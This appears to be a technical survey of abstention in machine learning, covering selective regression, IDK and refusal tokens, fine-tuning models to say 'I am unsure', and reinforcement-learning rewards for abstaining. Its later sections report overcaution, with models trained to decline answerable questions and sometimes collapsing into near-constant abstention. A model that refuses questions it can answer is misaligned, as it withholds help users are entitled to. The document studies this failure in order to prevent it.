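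The obvious way to abstain is to reject inputs with wide intervals. If an interval contains the correct answer, the prediction is off by at most the interval's width, so rejecting wide intervals limits large errors. But width is a poor guide to whether an interval misses the answer, because a wider interval is more likely to contain it.

SelPI has two gates and answers only if both accept the input. One gate trains on the interval loss and learns to reject inputs whose intervals are likely to miss the true value. The other trains on the squared error of the prediction and learns to reject inputs whose predictions are likely to be far off. If each gate accepts 85% of inputs, at least 70% must pass both, because each gate rejects only 15%. During training, a penalty discourages the gates from falling below this minimum, and auxiliary outputs learn from every example, as in SelectiveNet.

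Rubi and Katz tested how well each signal ranked failures on 18 tabular datasets. The table gives the median chance that a signal ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A large error here means an above-median error on an input whose interval contained the answer.

| Signal | Interval misses | Large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Interval width | 0.38 | 0.72 |
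| Gate trained on intervals | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Gate trained on predictions | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Interval width was worse than guessing at finding misses, so rejecting wide intervals tended to discard successful ones. Width was still better than either gate at finding large errors among captured answers.

To compare the gates with width overall, Rubi and Katz used a score that adds the width of the interval to 40 times the distance by which it misses the correct answer. Lower scores are better. An interval from 100 to 140 months scores 40 if the correct answer is 120. An interval from 118 to 122 months misses a correct answer of 125 by 3 months, so it scores 4 + 40 × 3 = 124.

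The learned gate beat a width threshold on all 18 datasets when both used the same predictions and intervals. It closed a median of 87% of the gap between the width threshold and an oracle that ranks inputs by their actual loss, and a median of 65% for root-mean-square error. These percentages come from a simpler one-gate version, but the two-gate version had a lower root-mean-square error on every tabular dataset at matched coverage. At about 70% coverage, the intervals accepted by the two-gate version missed the true value 5.4% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the width threshold.

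Using the same network for both methods isolates the effect of the gate, but a developer would choose between complete systems. SelPI outperformed a separately trained interval network with a width threshold on 16 datasets and did worse on 3. Training for abstention had made some of SelPI's underlying predictions worse.

The gate's advantage is small when errors are about equally large on all inputs, because it has little basis for choosing between them. On a dataset of air pollution, it closed 34% of the gap on the interval score and 15% on root-mean-square error. For power-plant output, the figures were 53% and 16%. On about 172,000 photographs labelled with people's ages, they were 8% and less than 1%. SelectiveNet did better on these photographs, with a mean error of 6.3 years at 70% coverage. At 70% to 80% coverage, the best SelPI run had an error of 7.6 years and the median run 8.2.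 An interval network that made a prediction for every photograph had an error of 7.7 years, which is lower than that of a typical SelPI run, even though the SelPI run abstained on about a quarter of the photographs.

Rubi and Katz also used the RSNA bone-age images, but they treat the results as illustrative because they had only 200 test images. A threshold meant to accept 90% of X-rays accepted 68%, and one meant to accept 30% accepted none. At 70% to 80% coverage, the median SelPI run had an error of 16.2 months, slightly worse than SelectiveNet's 15.9. Both errors are much larger than that of the winning contest network, which was off by about 4.3 months without abstaining.

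SelPI's results mostly favor joint training, contrary to the theory of Li and colleagues. When Rubi and Katz froze a trained interval network and added a gate later, the error at 50% coverage rose by a median of 5.6% across the 18 tabular datasets. It rose on 15 of them but fell by as much as 20% on the others, so developers may need to try both methods on their own data.

### Withholding forecasts

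Interval width can also be a poor guide when a model is applied to new data. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* tests this on monthly tourism forecasts, using gates developed on other economic data. When the system rejected the 40% of forecasts with the widest intervals, the average relative error on the rest rose from 0.288 to 0.325. Rejecting forecasts at random would have left the error roughly unchanged.

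The paper's own gate uses features of the most recent observations, such as trend and seasonality, without using the forecast itself. It predicts the error's percentile among other errors on the same series, so its output has the same meaning for a series in the hundreds as for one in the millions. After adapting to earlier tourism data, the gate reduced the error to 0.215 at the same abstention rate. Always rejecting the worst forecasts would have given 0.172. A much simpler score, based on how much recent forecasting errors had varied, achieved 0.228.

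### What happens with an X-ray of a foot

The variance rule does not apply to invalid inputs. σ²(x) is the variance of the correct answer, and a foot has no correct bone age. A network with a σ output will still give a σ for the foot, but that output was trained only on hands. If the network's features for a sharp, well-positioned foot resemble those for a sharp hand, σ may be small enough that the model answers.

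Estimates based on similar examples have the same weakness. One rejector that Li and colleagues describe predicts an input's loss by averaging the losses on validation examples, giving more weight to those most like the input. Because only the relative weights matter, a foot unlike every hand in the validation set would still get the average loss of the hands it resembles most.

A fixed abstention rate could make the problem worse. Suppose a model must abstain on 10% of inputs, and 10% of the unlabelled inputs used to set the threshold are feet with a small σ. The model would abstain only on difficult hands and make a prediction for every foot, so its abstention recall on invalid inputs would be zero.

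Rubi and Katz acknowledge that their gates abstain on hard inputs, and they tested no invalid ones. They did examine unusual but valid inputs, all of which had correct answers. For each tabular dataset, they found the variable most closely related to the error and examined the 20% of test inputs with the highest values of that variable. With thresholds set for 70% coverage, the gate's abstention rate rose by a median of 19 percentage points on these inputs, compared with 5 points for interval width. However, they chose the variable after seeing the errors.

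Barnes and Barnes came closest to testing invalid inputs in an experiment with damaged maps. In 30% of the temperature maps, they replaced some values with −4.0, as if a sensor had failed. The network abstained on 30% of test maps and had a lower error than the baseline. But each damaged map was still labeled with the number calculated from the original, so a correct answer existed and the map was ambiguous, not invalid. The training set contained the same kind of damage, so the experiment doesn't show how the network would handle a new fault.

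Their El Niño experiment suggests one way to use σ for invalid inputs. Shuffling the answers taught the network to give unpredictable maps a large σ. Developers could similarly add images of feet to the training set, labeled with random ages between 0 and 228 months. Those ages have a standard deviation of about 66 months, so a network that learned this spread would abstain on feet for any reasonable c. But it would also be learning from invented ages, which is unnecessary if the network has a separate validity output.

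The abstention rule for two-part models can combine the validity output with the variance by using σ(x)² as the expected loss on a valid input. Suppose answering an invalid input incurs a loss of 1,000 and abstaining incurs a loss of 100. A foot with σ = 5 months could pass a variance threshold, but if the model gives it a 2% chance of being valid, the expected loss from answering is about 980. For a blurred hand with σ = 8 months and a 95% chance of being valid, the expected loss is 50 + 60.8 = 110.8. The model should abstain on both because each expected loss exceeds 100, even though the hand's variance is only 64.

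## Abstention tokens and phrases in language models

A language model can abstain with a reserved token or in ordinary words such as "I don't know". A reserved token is easier to threshold and count, but the model has to learn its meaning from scratch. Training a model to abstain in either way can greatly reduce wrong answers, but the model often also abstains on many questions it could have answered correctly.

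### A reserved token or ordinary words

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a reserved token at the first step can serve as a gate score, as with the ⊥ token for regression models. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) uses this approach with training data in which a "refuse" token comes before every refusal and a "respond" token before every other response. Developers can choose a threshold for the refuse token's probability after training. The paper also tests five refuse tokens for different reasons to decline. The model learns to follow a refuse token with a refusal, but this isn't guaranteed, and it may still answer.

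An abstention phrased in ordinary words is harder to threshold because its first token is often ambiguous. A response that begins with "I" could continue as "I don't know" or "I think it was 1911". Developers can add up the probabilities of typical openings, such as "I cannot", but *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) points out that someone has to list them by hand. Fixing the wording is simpler. Feng and colleagues trained a model to abstain with one sentence beginning with "sorry" and used the probability of that word as the score.

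Abstentions in ordinary words are harder to detect than a reserved token, which software can find by exact match. Wen and colleagues list five types of abstention, including rejecting the question's premise and presenting several views without choosing one. A keyword search will find "I don't know" but miss "Marie Curie won only two Nobel Prizes", which rejects the premise of a question about her third. A model that has a reserved token may still abstain in words. Cohen and colleagues read 200 responses in which their largest model with an IDK token failed to give the correct answer, and found that 16% were abstentions such as "unknown" or "mystery".

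Training a model to abstain with a phrase such as "I don't know" is easier than training it to use a new token, because the phrase already has a learned meaning, while the new token's embedding starts out random.

### How the IDK token gets its meaning

Cohen and colleagues teach the IDK token with ordinary text. The text itself supplies the correct next token at every position, and normal training rewards the model only for the probability it gives to that token. Their method moves a share λ of the target from the correct token to IDK:

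λ = Π · (1 − p_gold / p_max)

Here p_gold is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, and p_max is the highest probability that it gives to any token. Π sets the maximum share and is 0.5 in the main experiments. The loss is

−(1 − λ) · log p_gold − λ · log p_IDK

Suppose the text names the capital of a country, and the model gives the right city a probability of 0.1 and a wrong one 0.5. Then λ = 0.5 × (1 − 0.1/0.5) = 0.4, so the correct city gets 60% of the target and IDK gets 40%. If the right city had been a close second, at 0.45, λ would be only 0.05. If it had been the top choice, λ would be zero, and the model would get the ordinary loss plus a penalty for false positives:

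−log(1 − p_IDK)

This penalty discourages the model from putting probability on IDK when its prediction is right.

With Π at 0.5, the correct token always keeps at least half of the target, so IDK is never the best output for a single example, but it can be the best output on average. Suppose the model's best guess is right with probability a, and the remaining probability is spread over many rare tokens. λ is 0 when the guess is right and close to 0.5 when it is wrong, so the guess gets an average share of a and IDK gets 0.5 · (1 − a). IDK has the larger share when a is below one third, and the penalty for false positives lowers this threshold slightly. This is roughly Chow's rule with an abstention penalized two thirds as much as an error.

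The result is different when there are only a few plausible answers. If three candidates have chances of 40%, 35% and 25%, their probabilities are close together, and IDK gets only about a tenth of the probability. The model will answer even though its best guess is more likely to be wrong than right.

The method needs no labelled questions because the text's own next tokens serve as labels. But the model never sees an invalid question paired with IDK during training, so the token reflects uncertainty about the next word, not a judgement that the question has no answer. A model can be unsure of the next word without lacking a fact, since ordinary text often allows several good continuations. Cohen and colleagues suggest restricting the method to tokens such as names, where a wrong prediction is more likely to be a factual error.

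### What the IDK token achieved

The main tests, from 2024, used Mistral-7B, which was released in 2023. After further training on a billion tokens, the model either completed factual sentences or produced the IDK token. In the table, the first number in each cell is precision, the share of the model's answers that were correct. The second is the share of all questions it answered correctly.

| Method | PopQA | TriviaQA | LAMA Google-RE |
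|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.5 / 35.5 | 52.0 / 52.0 | 48.1 / 48.1 |
| Confidence threshold | 64.6 / 20.6 | 70.4 / 41.1 | 60.0 / 40.0 |
| Semantic entropy | 68.7 / 20.4 | 68.5 / 52.5 | 70.1 / 38.9 |
| IDK token | 78.1 / 20.5 | 72.5 / 52.0 | 71.1 / 40.6 |

The confidence threshold applies to the first token of the answer. Semantic entropy generates several answers and abstains unless more than half of them mean the same thing, so it takes much more computation than generating a single response.

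On PopQA, wrong answers fell from 64.5% of questions to about 6%, but the model also lost more than 40% of its correct answers. The other two methods lost just as many correct answers and improved precision less. On TriviaQA, the IDK token raised precision by 20.5 points without reducing the number of correct answers. Training the same model on the same text with the ordinary loss barely changed its scores, so the improvement came from the new objective, not from extra knowledge.

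Cohen and colleagues also changed parts of the objective to see what each contributed. Increasing Π raised IDK recall (the share of the original model's errors on which the trained model abstains) but slightly increased needless abstentions. Replacing the formula for λ with a constant or removing the penalty for false positives also increased needless abstentions.

Without a limit on λ and the penalty, training collapsed and the model put most of its probability on IDK almost everywhere. Even with both, the method failed on the two smallest models tested, which had 70 million and 160 million parameters. Their question-answering accuracy collapsed, and at the worst point none of the 160-million-parameter model's predictions were correct. This happened because the new token's starting probability was so small that the computer rounded it to zero. The loss contains −λ · log p_IDK, so it became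 enormous, and the resulting updates damaged the rest of the model. Cohen and colleagues think a slightly higher starting probability for IDK could prevent this, but they didn't test it.

IDK tokens are also harder to use in long texts. A summary has hundreds of positions where the model might be uncertain, and an IDK token in the middle of a sentence doesn't show the reader which claim is in doubt. Cohen and colleagues ignored the token when they tested summaries. Quality fell only slightly, but the model could no longer use the token to abstain.

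### Stopping partway through an answer

Models that solve problems step by step can go wrong long after the first token. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) treat abstention as an action the model can take at any point. They add the symbol ⊥ to the vocabulary, and choosing it ends the response. A correct final answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and ⊥ earns a fixed reward r between 0 and 1. The developer sets r according to how useful the alternative to answering is, such as passing the problem to a person.

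Let V be the probability that the response will end in a correct answer, given everything the model has written so far. The rule is to stop as soon as

V < r

This is Chow's rule with d = 1 − r, applied at every token. Suppose r is 0.3 and a problem starts with V = 0.5. After a few lines, half of all attempts are on a good path, with V = 0.9, and half are on a bad one, with V = 0.1. A system that decides from the question alone will always answer, because 0.5 is greater than r, and its average reward will be 0.5. A system that abstains partway through the bad attempts will average 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

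Davidov and colleagues prove that, if V is known exactly, this rule never yields less reward than answering every time or deciding from the question alone. It can yield less than waiting, though, because a bad attempt may recover and V doesn't include the option of abstaining later. Suppose V has fallen to 0.2, and the next line will show whether the attempt succeeds. Abstaining now yields 0.3. Waiting for that line and abstaining only if the attempt fails yields an average of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. Davidov and colleagues also prove that the rule is optimal if the underlying model is optimal, but such a model would never get an answerable problem wrong, so this result tells us little about real models.

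In the experiments, a small network estimates V from the model's internal activations after each token, and the software stops the response when the estimate is too low. The model itself never learns to produce ⊥. To train the small network, the team generated complete solutions and labelled every partial solution by whether the final answer was correct.

The team tested the method on two collections of mathematics problems with two models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On OlympiadBench, which contains competition problems, Phi-3-mini solved 16% when it answered everything. When the system abstained on 90% of problems, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the best alternative method. Qwen's accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative. At 90% abstention, however, Phi-3-mini correctly solved only 6.4% of all problems, so abstaining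 discarded more than half of its correct answers.

One of the alternatives was a model fine-tuned to produce explicit "abstain" and "do not abstain" tokens. It often did no better than a model that never abstained, even when it made the decision partway through the solution. The usefulness of a reserved token therefore depends on how well the model is trained to use it. The small network also worked when it was trained on either collection and tested on the other. All the problems had correct answers, however, so these results concern the models' own errors, not invalid inputs.

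### Fine-tuning on "I am unsure"

Developers who prefer words can write the abstentions into a set of training examples. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, did this in two steps:

1. Give the model a set of questions with known answers, and sort them by whether it answers correctly.
2. Add "I am sure" after the correct answer to each question it got right, and "I am unsure" after the correct answer to each question it got wrong. Then fine-tune the model on both groups.

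After training, the model gives an answer. The software then prompts the model to say whether it is sure, and uses the probabilities of the answer and this reply as a confidence score. A variant replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty, so the model abstains directly.

Keeping the correct answers in the training data means training the model on facts it didn't know, which may make it more likely to invent other facts. In addition, "I am unsure" always follows a correct answer during training, but it should follow wrong answers when the model is used. The model therefore has to learn which questions are difficult for it rather than which answers are false.

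Zhang and colleagues also tested three models on questions that have no answer because they contradict common sense or mention invented concepts. The tuned models declined 87% to 99% of these invalid inputs, although their training was based on questions that all had answers. Models with ordinary fine-tuning declined at most 35%. The test sets contained only unanswerable questions, so the figures don't measure how often the same models would decline ordinary questions.

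### Does the skill transfer?

Zhang and colleagues call abstention a "meta-skill" that a model can learn on some tasks and use on others, but their evidence is mixed. They trained models on half of the subject areas in a dataset, then measured how well the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on the other half. Their method, R-Tuning, beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons, with results ranging from 13 points better to 3.5 points worse. When they trained on five datasets together, R-Tuning also beat ordinary fine-tuning on a sixth dataset not used in training.

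Feng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. When they fine-tuned models to abstain using one dataset and tested them on another, or trained one model on examples built from another's errors, the share of correct decisions about whether to abstain fell by as much as 33.8%. The two groups may disagree partly because they measured different things. Zhang and colleagues scored a ranking, which can stay good in a new domain even if the right threshold changes, while Feng and colleagues scored the decisions.

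*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) also found weaknesses in R-Tuning outside its training domain. It compared R-Tuning with a method that weights the training examples by how well the model knows the answers, using the same starting model and data for both. On SelfAware, a set that includes unanswerable questions, the precision of the "I don't know" responses was 74.7% with R-Tuning and 87.5% with the best version of the new method.

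The kind of error in the training examples could explain why transfer sometimes fails. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divides wrong answers into two groups by how much they depend on the subject of the question. The researchers stop the model from using information about the subject and measure how much its predictions change. An error is "associated" if they change a lot, which means the model has recalled the wrong thing about the subject, and "unassociated" if they change little, which means the model is mostly guessing. Associated errors are more common for well-known subjects.

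The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to decline questions from one group while still answering other questions it could get right. The table shows how often each tuned model declined new questions.

| Training examples for declining | Unassociated errors | Associated errors | Correctly known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated errors | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| Associated errors | 23.5% | 33% | Not stated |

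The first model learned to recognise guesses, which resemble one another inside the model. It declined questions that led to associated errors no more often than questions whose answers it knew, and internally these errors resemble correct recall. Invalid questions about famous people, such as one about Marie Curie's third Nobel Prize, might cause the same difficulty, but the experiment didn't include any.

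Training can also make a model decline too often. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests models that answer using retrieved documents. For one 3-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning with Trust-Align raised abstention recall from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model then attempted only 43.6% of answerable questions. Before fine-tuning, it could answer 43.2% of the questions it later wrongly declined. A 7-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. *DeclineCraft* concludes that such training shifts the balance between answering unanswerable questions and declining answerable ones, without improving the trade-off between them.

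The fine-tuning method may also matter. Wen and colleagues describe a study in which updating all of a model's weights caused over-abstention and a loss of general ability. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, reduced both problems.

### Inside the model

Even models without special training often have an internal signal that a question is unanswerable. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it acts on this signal. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three collections of answerable and unanswerable questions.

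They first collected the tokens with which models begin an abstention in words. Just before the model writes its first token, they computed

margin = (highest raw score of any other token) − (highest raw score of an abstention token)

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The sign correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain 97.6% of the time, so the first token of an abstention phrase can be almost as informative as a reserved token if someone has compiled the list. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions but still positive for 27% of them.

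The components in a language model's successive layers each add their output to a running total, so the margin is approximately a sum of contributions, some towards answering and others towards abstaining. To find the important components, Nguyen and colleagues gave each one a setting between 0 (off) and 1 (on). They adjusted the settings to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while also pushing every setting towards 1 in one run and towards 0 in another. The components whose settings resisted this push form what the researchers call the commit-abstain circuit, which contained a median of 5.2% of all components.

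Nguyen and colleagues describe a race that abstention often loses. Components that promote answering tend to come in earlier layers, and those that promote abstention come later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Amplifying the two groups supports part of this account:

- **Answer-promoting components.** Moderate amplification reduced wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 21.0% but raised answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 41.8%. Extreme amplification almost eliminated wrongful abstentions.
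- **Abstention-promoting components.** Moderate amplification reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even when the researchers multiplied their output by 1,000, the models still answered some unanswerable questions.

When the researchers switched off the group of components that promotes answering, 31.7% of decisions to abstain turned into answers, and only 3.4% changed the other way. If these components only pushed the model to answer, removing them should have had the opposite effect. They seem instead to carry much of the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions, so developers couldn't stop the model from answering unanswerable questions by turning them down.

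Reading the circuit was more useful than amplifying it. A small network that used the components' separate contributions made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. It also reduced wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. A similar network trained on randomly chosen components achieved 69.4%, which suggests that the researchers had found the right ones. However, an existing detector that reads a model's full activations achieved 79.2%, so isolating the circuit added only about two points. On two collections it had not seen, the circuit-based network beat the margin by an average of 6.9 points. The study covers only unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to valid ones.

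### Output formats that remove the option

Software around a model can prevent it from abstaining when it otherwise would. This often happens with tool calls, where a model either chooses a program to run, such as a weather service, or declines because none is suitable. Developers often restrict the model to a fixed list of tool names to avoid malformed output. If the list has no option such as "None", the model cannot abstain. The same is true of a regression model that writes its answers as tokens but is only allowed to write numbers.

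*Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) shows that recall can fall even when "None" is on the list. Lee tested three small models on 200 requests where one of ten possible tools was right and 200 where none was. The prompt always told the model to reply "None" if no tool applied. The table shows the English-language results, in percent, when the model could write freely and when the software restricted it to the ten tool names and "None".

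| Model | Abstention recall, free | Abstention recall, restricted | Right tool chosen, free | Right tool chosen, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.0 | 35.5 | 26.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 77.0 | 50.5 | 33.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.0 | 48.2 | 12.9 | 72.5 |

Across English and Korean, the restriction clearly reduced abstention recall in four of six cases and clearly raised it in none. It also improved the models' ability to name the right tool in every case, so accuracy over all requests rose by an average of 7.7 points. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss the drop in abstention recall.

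One likely reason is that the restriction removes some ways of abstaining but not others. Suppose a model gives a probability of 50% to starting a sentence such as "The answer is None", 20% to "None" alone, 25% to a weather tool and 5% to everything else. Without the restriction, it will start the sentence and abstain. With the restriction, it can't start the sentence, so it will choose the weather tool, which is more likely than "None". An exploratory analysis by Lee fits this explanation. The harm was small when the forbidden tokens had less than about 48% of the probability, and grew steeply above that.

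Restricting a model's output usually also makes the model stop after one line, and Lee measured this effect separately. For the smallest model in Korean, the one-line limit alone lowered abstention recall by 20.0 points, and adding the list of permitted outputs raised it by 19.5 points. This recovery came from making answers readable, not from better judgement. Of the 698 cases overall in which adding the list turned a failure into a correct abstention, 545 had previously contained no readable answer.

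The models had at most 4 billion parameters and ran on a single software system, so the size of the loss may differ for larger models or other software. Developers can check for the loss by measuring abstention recall with the restriction switched on and off. Training the model to begin every abstention with the exact word or token on the permitted list should reduce the loss, because the restriction would no longer block the way the model usually declines.

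## Rewarding abstention in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own responses rather than learning from example responses, as it does in fine-tuning. A grader gives each response a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers can therefore teach abstention by choosing the rewards for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The best rewards are easy to derive for a model that always maximises its score, but real training can produce a model that abstains on questions it could answer.

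Some questions have a correct answer that a particular model doesn't know. Others, such as those with a false premise, have no correct answer. Most researchers have trained models only on the first kind.

### Why rewarding only correct answers teaches guessing

Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and everything else, including abstaining, gets 0. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is p. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by answering every question, even when it has only a 1% chance of being right.

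*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about both training and benchmarks. It recommends penalising errors, giving abstentions zero or partial credit, and telling the model what the penalty is, according to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026).

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with rewards of 1 and 0 and no penalty for wrong answers. They used Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that all have answers. Correct answers rose from 38.7% to 56.3%, but abstentions fell from 6% to zero, so every remaining failure was a wrong answer.

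If nobody can answer a question, every response to it earns 0 under this scheme, so the model learns nothing from it. The model can still carry over a habit of always answering from other questions. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Song, Shi and Zhao in which reinforcement learning made models less likely to decline unanswerable maths problems. Adding such problems to the training set, with a reward for declining them, restored the models' tendency to decline.

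Now suppose that a wrong answer costs λ and abstaining still earns 0. Answering is worthwhile only if

p − λ · (1 − p) > 0, or p > λ/(1 + λ)

Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and loses λ for a wrong answer. It maximizes its expected reward by answering only when its probability of being correct, p, exceeds λ/(1 + λ). This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 1/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses rewards of +1, 0 and −1, which sets the threshold at 50%. For a question nobody can answer, p is zero, so any penalty above zero makes abstaining the better choice.

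### The abstention trap

TruthRL and most of the later methods use an algorithm called GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and the algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows the advantages for groups of eight responses under TruthRL's rewards.

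| Group | Correct answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 correct, 1 wrong, 2 abstentions | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |
| 1 correct, 5 wrong, 2 abstentions | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 abstentions | – | 0 | – |

In the third group, the advantages would be the same whether the penalty for a wrong answer was 0.01 or 100, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. Abstention is reinforced as long as its reward is higher than that of a wrong answer.

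Gao and colleagues found that this kind of group causes what they call the abstention trap:

1. Early in training, the model answers many questions wrongly. Among the groups that can teach it about abstention, those with only wrong answers and abstentions are the most common.
2. Abstention has a positive advantage in all of these groups, so it becomes more likely.
3. The model attempts fewer answers, which gives it fewer chances to find correct ones and learn from them.
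4. Eventually, whole groups consist of abstentions. Every advantage is then zero, and the model stops learning from those questions.

Abstaining may be the right choice for the model at step 2. But the accuracy of the model trained with rewards of 1 and 0 rose by almost 18 points, so the abstaining model could have learned to answer many of the questions it abstained on reliably.

### A collapse that looks like progress

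Developers usually add a KL penalty to the training objective to discourage the model from drifting far from its original behaviour. In August 2026, Che and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail to stop a model from sliding into constant abstention.

Let a be the probability that the model answers a question. The model computes a from an internal score v, using a = 1/(1 + exp(−v)), and v starts at v₀. Two forces act on v during training:

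- force from the reward: a(1 − a) · (p − λ(1 − p))
- force from the KL penalty: a(1 − a) · β · (v₀ − v)

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Both contain the factor a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. The reward that should make the model answer easy questions and the penalty that should restore its old behaviour therefore fade together.

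This matters when the model adjusts v for many questions at once. Suppose that λ is 4.5, half the questions have a 90% chance of a correct answer, and the other half have a 20% chance. Answering an easy question earns 0.45 on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4, so the best policy is to answer only the easy ones. But a model that starts by answering everything averages −1.48 per question, and the quickest way to raise its score is to answer all questions less often. This lowers a for the easy questions too, and by the time the losses on hard questions have stopped, the forces are too weak to raise it again. Meanwhile, the average reward has climbed from −1.48 towards zero, so the training chart makes it look as if the model is learning.

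The collapse requires that answering everything loses points on average, that the questions share the internal signal that determines whether the model answers, and that abstention is an action the model chooses during training. In the class of models that Che and colleagues analysed, removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse.

Group-based advantages add another problem once answers are rare. If a group of eight has seven abstentions and one answer, the answer's advantage is +2.65 when right and −2.65 when wrong, regardless of λ. The effective penalty becomes 1, and the threshold for answering moves to 50%. With λ at 4.5, the threshold should be 82%, but the algorithm would encourage answers to questions with, say, a 60% chance of success.

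Che and colleagues tested the collapse on Qwen2.5-1.5B with trivia questions that have answers. They restricted the model's first token to one of two options, answer or refuse. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer these questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, then recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

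The control is good evidence that losses on hard questions made the model stop answering easy ones. But the researchers built the training mixture so that answering everything would lose points, and they did not test free-form abstentions. Answering everything is less likely to lose points under TruthRL's penalty of 1 than under a harsh penalty, which may be why TruthRL reported no such collapse.

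### When accuracy can catch up

In November 2026, Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether a model's starting accuracy predicts the penalty at which abstention becomes dominant. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that all have answers. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered. Setting λ/(1 + λ) equal to 0.701 gives a critical penalty of λ = 0.701/0.299 = 2.34.

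They trained the model for 100 steps at penalties above and below this value. Their version of GRPO subtracts the group average but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the penalty still affects training.

| Penalty | Multiple of 2.34 | Accuracy needed | Abstentions on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 65% | 3% |
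| 2.93 | 1.25 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

At the highest penalty, the model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A model that applied the threshold to each problem separately would have kept answering those.

Based on its starting accuracy, the model trained at 1.25 times the critical penalty should have collapsed into abstention, but it kept answering 94% of problems. Training also improved its maths, raising its accuracy above the required 75% within 40 steps. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between improving answers and spreading abstentions. At four times the critical penalty, accuracy reached only 77% to 80% before the model stopped answering. Only one run narrowly avoided collapse, though accuracy also rose at the lowest penalty, where the model hardly abstained, so the improvement wasn't just a result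 of skipping hard problems.

None of the four penalties produced a model that was good at choosing when to abstain. The model trained with a penalty of 1.25 times the critical value abstained on 11% of the problems it had originally solved in at most five of eight attempts, and on 1% of the rest. Models trained with lower penalties still answered most of the problems on which their original success rate was below the threshold.

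One remedy is to start with a mild penalty and raise it only when the model's accuracy exceeds λ/(1 + λ). Bottman and Oblomkov tested such a schedule on logic puzzles, where a model could either attempt a checkable answer or take a smaller reward for an unchecked one. On the easier puzzles, four models trained on harsh terms from the start chose the checkable answer much less often at first but later recovered, while one that started on generous terms avoided this drop. The schedule also led to better final results on harder puzzles, where three runs that started on generous terms ended up choosing the checkable answer 78% to 82% of the time, compared with 20% to 47% for three trained on harsh terms throughout. They did not test the schedule on abstention.

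### Rewards that follow the model's ability

KARL applies a similar idea to factual questions by changing the rewards according to what the model currently knows. If at least one response in a group is correct, the question counts as solvable, so correct answers earn +1 and both wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If no response is correct, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1.

Training has two stages. In the first, part of the data uses a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for both wrong answers and abstentions. A group with no correct answers then has no effect on the model, because all its rewards are equal. This lets the model improve its answers without falling into the trap. In the second stage, all the data use KARL's rewards, which teach the model to abstain where it still makes errors. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percent, on two sets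 of answerable questions.

| Training | Natural Questions: correct / abstained / wrong | TriviaQA: correct / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 71.6 / 1.3 / 27.1 |
| Rewards of 1 and 0 | 56.3 / 0 / 43.7 | 76.8 / 0 / 23.2 |
| TruthRL's rewards | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 61.4 / 32.3 / 6.3 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 67.9 / 23.5 / 8.6 |

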